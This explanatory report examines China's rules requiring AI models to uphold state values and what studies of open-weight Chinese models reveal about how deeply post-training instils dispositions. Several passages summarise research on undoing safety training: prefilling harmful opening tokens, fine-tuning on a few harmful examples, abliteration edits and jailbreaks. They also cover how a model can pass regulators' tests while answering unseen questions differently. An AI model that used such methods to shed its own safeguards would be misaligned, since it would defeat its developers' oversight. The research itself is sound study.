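# State-mandated value training in AI models as evidence on how deeply values can be instilled

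## What deep and shallow values are

Chinese regulations require generative AI services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese companies train their language models to handle political questions accordingly. Many of these companies publish the finished models for anyone to download. Outside researchers can therefore measure how deeply the companies' training instilled values that the state chose.

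One of the published models is GLM-Z1-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked it 32 questions in English on eight politically sensitive topics, including four questions about the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989. It answered all 32 accurately and in detail. Frank then asked it 16 questions in Chinese on the same topics. The model refused three or four (Frank's tables differ), on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, and its remaining answers leaned towards the official line. An automated judge scored those answers 3.75 on average, where 1 means neutral and 5 means pure party talking points. Answers to matched questions about Western events, such as the shooting of students at Kent State University in 1970, scored about 1.

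Sixteen questions is a small sample, and all the Chinese ones were accusatory or provocative, while the English set also included neutral ones. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model outside the Chinese rules, also refused nothing in English and refused about as often as GLM-Z1 in Chinese. The refusals alone therefore prove little. The two models differ more clearly in the answers they gave, with Phi-4-mini's averaging 1.83. In December 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. This split between languages is common, but two small Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba gave Frank official framing in both.

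### How a model acquires a disposition

A language model uses numerical weights to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It has learned a great deal about the world, since predicting text about chemistry or history takes some knowledge of the subject, but it has no consistent way of answering and may follow a question with another question.

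Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards the kinds of answers that people rated highly. A related method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to prefer the better of two candidate answers. A developer who wants the model to decline a question about Tiananmen, or to answer it in official terms, can add examples of such responses to any of these steps.

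Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training rewrites the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top of a neutral store of knowledge. Companies can also use filters to screen questions and block answers, but these are part of the product around the model. Researchers can avoid them by using a model with open weights, which are parameters that anyone may download, run, inspect and change. If the model still refuses on a researcher's own machine, with no added instructions, the refusal comes from the weights.

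A disposition is a tendency to do a certain thing under certain conditions, as glass tends to shatter when struck. The mandated disposition is a model's trained tendency to treat political questions as the state's rules require. It takes two main forms: refusal, and reframing, which replaces a factual account with the official narrative. *R1dacted* (2025) gives an example of each from DeepSeek's R1. The model apologised and declined to answer a question about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. It fluently answered one about Taiwan's independence movement, saying that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and that reunification will surely come. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it wrote none in either case.

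Calling such a tendency a value is a stronger claim than calling it a disposition. People say someone values honesty when a concern for honesty explains how that person acts across many situations, including new ones, and still does so under pressure. The word can apply to a model in the same functional sense, without assuming that the model has experiences or convictions. Refusing to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese is a disposition, but we can't tell whether it is part of something as general as a commitment to national unity without testing the model under different conditions.

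### Six tests of depth

A disposition is deep to the extent that it persists when the language, topic, prompt, weights or training change, and is integrated with the rest of what the model knows and does. The closest precedent, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), concerns facts rather than values. It implanted false claims in a language model, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. It then measured whether the model used the claims in related tasks and maintained them when challenged, and whether its internal representations of them resembled those of true claims. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) applies a similar distinction to values by testing whether models generalise deep values or shallow preferences. Six questions matter for a mandated disposition.

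- Does it hold in other languages? A person who thinks a subject unfit for discussion does not usually change their mind on switching from Chinese to English. GLM-Z1's behaviour does change.
- Does it extend sensibly to cases absent from training? Slocum and colleagues had their cake model write code for a smart oven. A political counterpart would be a protest that no training example mentioned, or a request to translate an account of 1989 instead of discussing it.
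- Does it withstand adversarial prompts? These include jailbreaks, inputs that someone designed to make a model act against its training, and plainer pressure, such as telling the model that its recent training was false.
- Does it survive further training and weight edits? Fine-tuning on a small set of new examples may undo it. So may abliteration, an edit that removes the direction in a model's internal activations along which refusal varies.
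- Does it pass to student models, which learn from another model's outputs? Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it answered that the evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".
- Does it connect with what the model knows? A model may give the official account while its internal states, and its answers to neighbouring questions, follow a different one.

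The results can conflict because the tests act on different parts of the model. When Slocum and colleagues wrote a false fact into the model's instructions, the model applied it across related tasks but often abandoned it in debate. After training on tens of thousands of synthetic documents, the model mostly held to the false claims when challenged. Even so, a model trained this way used a false inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but marked the law as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

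Political training gives equally mixed results. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared a Qwen model with an abliterated copy. The edit removed every refusal on 1989, but the edited model still affirmed in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The edit targets refusals, and a fluent official answer doesn't contain one. Ko also compared Bolt, a model from the American company NVIDIA, with an abliterated copy. Bolt affirmed the same claim about Taiwan with probability 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones, and abliteration shifted its overall scores by at most 0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1. Bolt's stance on Taiwan fails the language test outright but passes one test of weight edits. Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament. The study used heavily compressed copies of all four models, so the exact figures may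 not carry over to the full versions.

The wide spread of a behavior is also weaker evidence of a deep value than it looks, because a crude rule can affect more answers than a well-understood value does. For example, a model that declines whenever the word "Tiananmen" appears will also refuse a tourist's question about opening hours. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes how a model can meet an official limit on over-refusal and still decline harmless questions close to a sensitive topic.

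Training on correct examples can even reverse a model's judgments on other kinds of text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, added 2,000 correctly labelled examples to a model's fine-tuning data, each showing whether a person or an AI had written a news text. The model's judgments improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages they inverted, and it tended to take human messages for machine-written ones. It had apparently learned to rely on some feature that distinguishes human from AI news text but indicates the opposite in chats. The training did generalise beyond news, but the model learned something different from what the labels were meant to teach. A deep version of the mandated disposition would have to extend to an unlisted protest without affecting how the model answers the tourist's question.

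### Earlier hypotheses about shallow training

The idea that post-training changes a model only superficially is older than the research on Chinese censorship. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. The researchers took this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Thirteen of the 1,000 examples showed the model how to refuse a toxic or malicious request. These few examples gave it a recognisable disposition to respond safely, but a poor grasp of when that disposition applied.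 It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it failed most often where the intent was implicit.

Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), training on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school mathematics, produced far more correct answers than training on the 1,000 LIMA examples. An AI judge still preferred the LIMA-trained model's mathematics answers, though many were wrong. This casts some doubt on the original evidence, because preference ratings seem to reward style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) supports the hypothesis more, at least for one component of post-training, which mostly changed the style of answers and had its effect mainly on their opening words.

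*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) made the claim precise. Let C(T, δ) be the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, and C(T, δ | θ) the length of the shortest such program with access to a model's weights θ. The hypothesis then states that for many useful tasks, C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small when θ is pretrained. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Reaching a base model's best performance typically took megabytes to gigabytes, but post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. On this account, post-training supplies access to abilities the model already has, and a few kilobytes can change behaviour a great deal.

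Laubrock's measurements broadly agree. Across six base models and their post-trained versions, post-training mainly changed how the models used information they already represented when answering. However, in the two models with saved copies from each training stage, the change was in the weights of the early layers, not just those near the output.

A second hypothesis concerns safety training, which teaches models to decline harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fed the same harmful answers to safety-trained models and their base versions and compared the predictions token by token. They measured the difference using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence was high for the first few tokens of the answer and much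 lower afterwards, so the training had mostly changed how answers begin.

The researchers then used this to make models more or less harmful by writing the start of their answers. The base model Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot". When the researchers supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models went from almost never giving harmful answers to giving them more than half the time. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. Qi and colleagues attribute the weakness to the training data, in which almost no example starts harmfully and then recovers. Adding such examples made the models more robust.

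So this kind of shallowness comes from a particular way of training, and developers can reduce it. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with standard preference training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal recognition of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, although it shows mainly at the special tokens that open the assistant's turn. A model can still recognize harm long after its trained refusal has failed. All these results concern refusals, so they give good reason to expect a refusal about Tiananmen to be fragile, but much less reason to expect the same of reframing, which does not depend on an opening apology.

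In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general mechanism called elasticity. They treat a language model as compressing its training data. According to their theorem, when the model is trained further on a little new data, its compression of each earlier dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. The pretraining dataset is much larger than the post-training one, so post-trained behaviour weakens first and the model drifts back towards its pretraining. They compare this to two springs in series, where the softer one stretches more.

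Their experiments support this, though only on models of at most 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Training a later checkpoint to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in every comparison. Models trained on more safe or positive examples also deteriorated faster at first under opposite training, then levelled off, and this effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and the group did not track elasticity through a whole training process because of the cost. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) has since extended the framework to individual training examples.

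Because of elasticity, retraining should pull a model back towards whatever its pretraining text contained. The mandated disposition should therefore be easy to remove if that text held factual accounts of 1989, but retraining would preserve it if the Chinese-language part of the text already followed the official line.

### The mandate as a natural experiment

Ideally, a study of value training would assign values to developers at random and compare the models they built. Nobody can do that, but governments sometimes create a rough substitute. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure. Its example is the minimum price that Scotland set for alcohol in 2018, which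 let researchers compare trends in alcohol-related deaths there with trends in England, which had no minimum price. A stricter definition, which *Natural experiments for the evaluation of place-based public health interventions* attributes to Dunning, requires exposure to be as good as random and classes weaker cases as quasi-experiments.

Frank calls political censorship in Chinese models a natural experiment, and in the broad sense it is one. The demand comes from outside the firms, its content is known, and it applies to many of them. CEIAS counts 611 generative AI services and 306 apps that had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025.

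Exposure to the mandate is far from random, though. Chinese developers also differ from American ones in their training text, their users and the models they build on, and any of these could produce a difference in political answers. The comparison group also includes NVIDIA's Bolt, whose documentation lists post-training data that Chinese developers' models helped to generate, although Ko could not tell whether this explains Bolt's answers on Taiwan. Models from firms under the mandate also differ from one another. On one set of Chinese-language political questions, human reviewers found propaganda in 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and in none from Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, which answered 88% of the questions accurately.

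## What Chinese law requires of models

Chinese rules on political content ban broad kinds of statement but let companies decide how to word acceptable answers, so firms under the same mandate can build models as different as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-4. The central text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in English from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the measures with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

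### The Interim Measures

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, which includes patriotism, harmony and democracy. The measures never define these values. They then prohibit content that incites subversion, separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity and social stability, promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, or spreads "fake and harmful information".

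Providers must also make their output more accurate and, under Article 7, improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. The measures have no rule for accurate statements that harm the nation's image, as a full account of the Tiananmen killings might. The technical standards that followed set a pass mark for avoiding prohibited content but not for general accuracy, so a company that has to choose between them has good reason to put the prohibitions first.

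Article 17 adds duties for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover any popular chatbot. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. A *Wall Street Journal* report of July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, describes this filing as approval, which most models need before release. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, report it, and correct the problem by measures such as further training the model.

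The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of the provider's nationality. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, so a laboratory may run an unrestricted model internally. In November 2026 Apple's AI service completed filing for tablets and laptops, according to a headline that accompanies Yicai's *133 New Generative AI Services Complete Filing in September and October* (2026). If a service based abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 allows the CAC to have it blocked.

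None of these articles mentions publishing weights. If a Chinese company posts a model on a foreign website and an American firm runs it for American customers, nobody has offered a service to the mainland public, so on a plain reading the measures do not apply. Whether they apply is less clear if people in the mainland download the model, because the definition of a provider includes those who offer services through programming interfaces "and other means".

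A company could apparently train a second, unrestricted version for export. But if it publishes the same model it runs in China, foreign users get a model with whatever training the domestic service needed. Published weights are therefore useful evidence of how companies train for the mandate, but they don't prove that regulators assessed those exact weights.

### From the law to a test

Two documents turn Article 4 into requirements a company can measure. The first is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The second is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which grew out of the first and took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the second, so some developers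 helped write the standard used to test their own models.

Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are kinds of content that violate core socialist values, and these closely follow the prohibitions in Article 4. Nine risks concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Article 4 requires providers to uphold core socialist values, but the standards test for this only by checking that the eight kinds of content are absent.

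Before collecting training data from a source, which may be a web domain, a supplier or an open dataset, a company must take a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means the first 29 risks, the company must leave that source out. It must sample again after collection and apply the same limit, then filter the remaining data using keywords, classification models and manual checks. A company that uses foreign text must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text. TC260's 2024 document also excluded any information that the authorities block under China's cybersecurity rules, but the data section of the 2025 standard does not repeat this clause.

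These percentages limit political text only loosely. Accounts of the 1989 killings make up a tiny share of any large collection of web pages, so a company could keep them all and still be far below 5%. The instruction to filter all the data also covers these accounts, but how well the filtering works depends on the company's own keywords and classifiers. If Ji and colleagues are right that retraining pulls a model back towards its pretraining text, how thoroughly companies filter that text matters a good deal.

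The company also prepares a keyword library and three banks of questions. The library should have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks, and the company should update it weekly. The first bank tests the content of answers and should hold at least 2,000 questions, including 50 for each risk concerning core values or discrimination and 20 for each other risk. The second holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third holds at least 500 that it should answer. These must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnicity, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company cannot comply by making its model refuse to discuss China.

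Actual question banks may be much larger. The *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Language Log put the number of test questions at 20,000 to 70,000, plus another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must decline. About half of this second set concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

### What a model must score

The two documents set the same numerical thresholds.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
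|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | at least 96% clean |
| Training data, by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data | at least 98% clean |
| Answers to the content bank | 1,000 questions | at least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

The assessor checks the content answers both by hand and automatically, and at least 90% must be acceptable in each check. With the smallest permitted samples, a model can pass with up to 100 unacceptable content answers. It can also answer up to 15 questions it should refuse and refuse up to 15 it should answer.

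These allowances could let a model pass the content test despite getting many political questions wrong. If a company builds the content bank to the minimum, 150 of its 2,000 questions must concern subversion, national security and image, or separatism, which is about 75 in a random sample of 1,000. A model that got all of those wrong and everything else right would score about 92.5% and pass. The refusal test is stricter. At least 60 of the 500 questions in the second bank would concern the same three risks, or about 36 in a sample of 300, and a model that answered more than 15 of those would fail. With the proportions that the *Wall Street Journal* reported, about 150 of the 300 would be political, and the model would have to refuse at least 90% of them.

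A model that refused every question would pass the content test and the refusal test, because a refusal contains none of the 31 risks, but it would fail the test of questions it should answer. A model that answered every question in perfect official terms would fail the refusal test. To pass all three, a model has to learn which questions to decline and which to answer, and the company decides much of that itself when it writes the question banks. Neither document settles whether a model should answer a question about 1989, since the bank of questions to refuse must cover threats to social stability and the bank of questions to answer must cover history.

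The company also has some discretion over the mix of languages in its tests. Unlike the 2024 document, the 2025 standard calls for the banks to cover every language the service supports, but it sets no minimum for each. If one question in twenty were in English, a model could mishandle all the English questions and still pass every test. A model like GLM-Z1, which answered Frank's English questions freely but refused some of the Chinese ones, could therefore comply, although Zhipu has not shown how it composes its tests.

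Some of these numbers are more binding than others. In the 2024 document, the percentages are mandatory, but the 2,000 questions and the 10,000 keywords are in provisions worded with "should", which do not affect the overall result. In the 2025 standard, the 90% mark and the 5% limit on data sources are in the main text, but the sizes of the banks and the refusal percentages appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". The 2025 standard is also labelled GB/T, which means it is a recommended standard. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, consider it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

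In both documents, though, assessors mark the model's output before any further processing, so a filter that deletes bad answers cannot raise the score. This gives companies a strong reason to train the disposition into the weights, and it helps explain why outsiders find it in models they run on their own machines.

A high score reveals little about how a model arrives at its answers. A model could pass by refusing whenever it meets a listed word, by repeating memorised official phrases, or by connecting the official account with everything else it knows about Chinese history, provided its answers avoid the 31 risks and it refuses the right questions. The assessor does not check whether the model's answers to related questions are consistent, or whether it keeps to its position under argument. The 2025 standard calls for companies to monitor users' input for adversarial attacks but sets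 no score for resisting them. Companies must reassess a model after their own important updates, but the testing sections do not cover changes that others make to published weights.

Companies may also train for the test. The 2025 standard suggests keeping a bank of questions known to draw risky answers from the model, and using it to optimise the model and then test it again. The testing methods do not require questions the model has never seen. Woo reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that specialised agencies now help AI companies pass. Such coaching improves answers to familiar questions, but not necessarily to new ones.

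### How companies comply

A company can act at five points, but only post-training and the filtering of pretraining data affect the model's weights. For post-training, the standards distinguish "functional" examples, which teach a model to do tasks, from "safety" examples, which make its answers safer. A reviewer must approve every safety example, but functional examples need only spot checks in each batch. People who write or label examples may not review the same task. These rules give the company close control over the data that instils the disposition, even though the final test covers only outputs.

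The other three means are part of the service, so a downloaded model comes without them. A system prompt is a set of instructions the company places before the user's text, for example to follow official positions on Taiwan. The standards' sections on models do not mention system prompts, so it is unclear whether a company may use one during the test. Input filters check what users type. The 2024 document required a company to take measures such as suspending the service after three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 version lets each company set its own limits. Output filters check the answer before or while the user sees it.

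When a model runs on a phone, the company cannot route every answer through its own servers, so the 2025 standard requires a security module on the device. The module checks the model's output against a keyword library, which it updates whenever the phone is online. This filters the output without changing the model's weights.

Companies keep working on filters even though filters do not count towards the content score. Xinhuanet's *CAC Carries Out First Phase of "Clear and Bright" Campaign on AI Applications* (2026) reports that Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of content against known digital fingerprints. Zhipu built a moderation model for conversations in which the user's intention reverses over several turns. DeepSeek added checks to its data collection for samples planted to manipulate the model. The report does not say how much of this work concerns politics.

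### Enforcement and the rules of 2026

Enforcement starts with a report from the company. TC260's 2024 document lets a company assess itself or hire an outside agency. The firm's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legality must sign a self-assessment. Article 19 of the measures requires companies to cooperate with inspections and to explain the sources of their training data, their labelling rules and their algorithms. The 2025 standard gives assessors a method for this, which includes sampling at least 10% of the records of data-source checks. Article 21 lets regulators issue warnings, order corrections, suspend a service and refer crimes for prosecution.

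The CAC's *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services as of 31 October, about twice the 611 that CEIAS had counted a year earlier. Another 955 applications had registered with local offices because they call a model that someone else has already filed, up from 306. Each must display the name of its model and a filing or registration number. An app built on DeepSeek's filed model depends on DeepSeek's compliance, so the CAC can influence many products through a smaller number of models.

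The CAC also runs campaigns, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed special campaign "Clear and Bright"* describes one that began on 30 April 2025 and was to last three months. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that by 20 June regulators had also removed more than 960,000 items of content and closed over 3,700 accounts. The campaign mainly targeted face-swapping, voice-cloning and unlabelled AI content, so these figures are weak evidence of how strictly the CAC polices political answers.

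A second campaign, which began in April 2026, dealt more directly with models. CGTN's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists model registration and safety review among the campaign's subjects. Xinhuanet reports that in the first phase, regulators acted against more than 14,000 products, including websites, apps and AI agents, for faults such as failing to file a model or filtering too weakly. They also had nine open-source datasets taken down. The published totals list no open-weight models and do not separate political violations from the rest.

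The Interim Measures remain the basis of the system, and the CAC still cited them in its announcement of November 2026. The new rules that year mostly extend regulation to particular products. One set, which took effect on 15 July, covers services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user (Japanese translation in City-Yuwa, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Human-like Interactive AI Services*, 2026). The CAC also published draft rules on digital humans in April (Han Kun Law Offices, *Catalogue of New Regulations*, 2026) and a draft revision of its general rules for internet services in July (summarised in Mok, *Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*, 2026). A general AI law is still in preparation, and the state planning agency said in July that it was speeding up the legislation (Merits & Tree, *Artificial Intelligence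 Monthly*, 2026).

### Mandates in other countries

Russia has adopted the closest parallel to China's rules. In July 2026 President Putin signed a framework law on AI (Goncharuk, 2026, *Putin Signed a Framework Law on Regulating AI*). It creates two official categories, "sovereign" and "national" models, which must both conform to Russian law and to "traditional spiritual and moral values". Sputnik's *Russian State Duma Passes AI Regulation Bill* (2026) explains that Russian companies must develop both kinds, but that a national model may include foreign components under open licences. A Russian company could presumably build a national model on Chinese weights, and would then have to check it for answers mandated by the Chinese state. The Russian requirement applies to models that seek one of the two titles, whereas the Chinese rules cover every service open to the public. The law leaves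 much of the detail to later government rules, and some provisions start to apply on 1 March 2027, according to Melnikova (2026) in *State Duma Passes Law on Regulating AI Technologies*.

In the United States, an executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not slant their answers towards ideological dogmas. The order's main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Companies may still sell other models to everyone else. No published study appears to have measured whether the Russian or the American mandate has changed models' answers, but researchers have tested Chinese models extensively.

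## Where the behaviour comes from

A Chinese chatbot's reply to a question about Tiananmen can reflect state-influenced text in its pretraining data, the company's post-training, or filters around the service. Only post-training is value training in the strict sense, because the company chooses a response and adjusts the weights until the model gives it. A slant absorbed from web text is weak evidence of how well a developer can instil a value on purpose, and a filter doesn't change the model at all. Users often can't tell which of these produced a reply, so researchers have to infer it from comparisons.

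### Chinese and American models compared

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek, from 2025. The American models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an uncensored variant of Llama 2. Each model received 145 questions on Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations, although Ernie Bot completed fewer at some settings. The questions covered events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had singled out for blocking.

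In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8%. The researchers counted short answers with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals, a rule that matched human and AI judgments more than 90% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

About 22% of DeepSeek's responses missed the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the GPT models. One Chinese model disputed the question, replying that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist with expertise in nuclear weapons. The reply about Wei looks like trained behaviour, but the one about Liu could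 be a guess by a model trained on little text about him. Pan and Xu acknowledge that sparse knowledge can produce such errors.

Chinese models may refuse more often than American ones because their developers use more Chinese text, from which censors have already removed many accounts of protests and dissidents. BaiChuan, ChatGLM and DeepSeek refused less in English than in Chinese (Ernie Bot was tested only in Chinese), but the language made much less difference than the country of origin. If the training text explained the whole gap, the Chinese models should behave much more like the American ones when they answer in English.

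This is good evidence that training text does not fully explain the behaviour, though a model uses the same weights in every language, so behaviour learned in one can appear in another. Other models also show a much wider gap between languages, as Kimi K2 Thinking did in CAISI's tests.

Chinese models might also refuse more because their developers had less computing power or served customers with different tastes. Either cause should affect harmless questions too. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations and top leaders, after checking that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each topic. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap with the American models shrank, so limited computing power and customer tastes are unlikely explanations. The result is weaker evidence against gaps in the training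 text, because Chinese text is easy to find on topics that Baidu covers.

The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less than the Chinese models that came out afterwards. The American models changed little between the two periods. Pan and Xu call this suggestive, but note that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its lower refusal rate equally well. A later model from Zhipu, ChatGLM's developer, supports their caution. GLM-4-9B came out well after the rules took effect, and human reviewers found no propaganda in its answers.

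The researchers describe their study as observational and cross-sectional, and write that it "does not establish a causal linkage" between regulatory pressure and the models' behaviour. They accept that training text and engineering choices may have contributed. Because they accessed the models through programming interfaces, some refusals may have come from a company's filters rather than its model.

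### State media in the pretraining text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much official writing gets into training data. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese portion of CulturaX, a public dataset of web text for training models, for documents that shared long passages with any of these articles.

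More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. This is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still include most of them.

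OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested the companies' models for signs of the same material. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media and checked whether the models could supply the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX.

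Waight and colleagues tested how such text affects a model by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model that had seen little Chinese. They trained three versions, one on scripted news, one on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and one on a random sample of other Chinese web text. Each version then went through standard post-training in English. An evaluator compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of the model without the added pretraining.

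After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 documents, the model trained on ordinary web text still answered that it was, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy and cited "people's democracy", a phrase from official doctrine.

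So a slant can come from pretraining alone and survive ordinary post-training. The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable, even slightly, and does not mean that 80% of the answers were propaganda. A model with so little Chinese in its original data may also be easier to sway than one trained on a lot of it. The researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they cannot tell how closely either experiment resembles commercial training.

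Commercial models show the pattern this mechanism would produce. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time for questions about China, but only about half the time for other questions. With an AI judge, the figure for questions about China was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The result also held for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

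Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of the local language. They asked roughly 134 questions per country, in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. This held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English. This is only a correlation, and countries with restricted media differ from others in many ways, but it suggests that the effect is not peculiar to Chinese. The researchers report that the memorisation, Chinese–English and 37-country results all held when they repeated the tests on the newest models available at publication.

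Censorship can also influence a model by removing text from the web. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish Chinese text that had been through state censorship or self-censorship from text that had not, and it was right 91% of the time. They used it in their tests and found signs of a bias towards censored text in every popular model they examined.

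This matters for the question of depth because OpenAI and Anthropic did not train their models to meet the Chinese mandate. Osmonbekov's article on the research, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026), notes that the findings do not show Beijing deliberately manipulating American models either. Some of the official framing in a Chinese model's answers would therefore probably be there even if its developer had not tried to add it.

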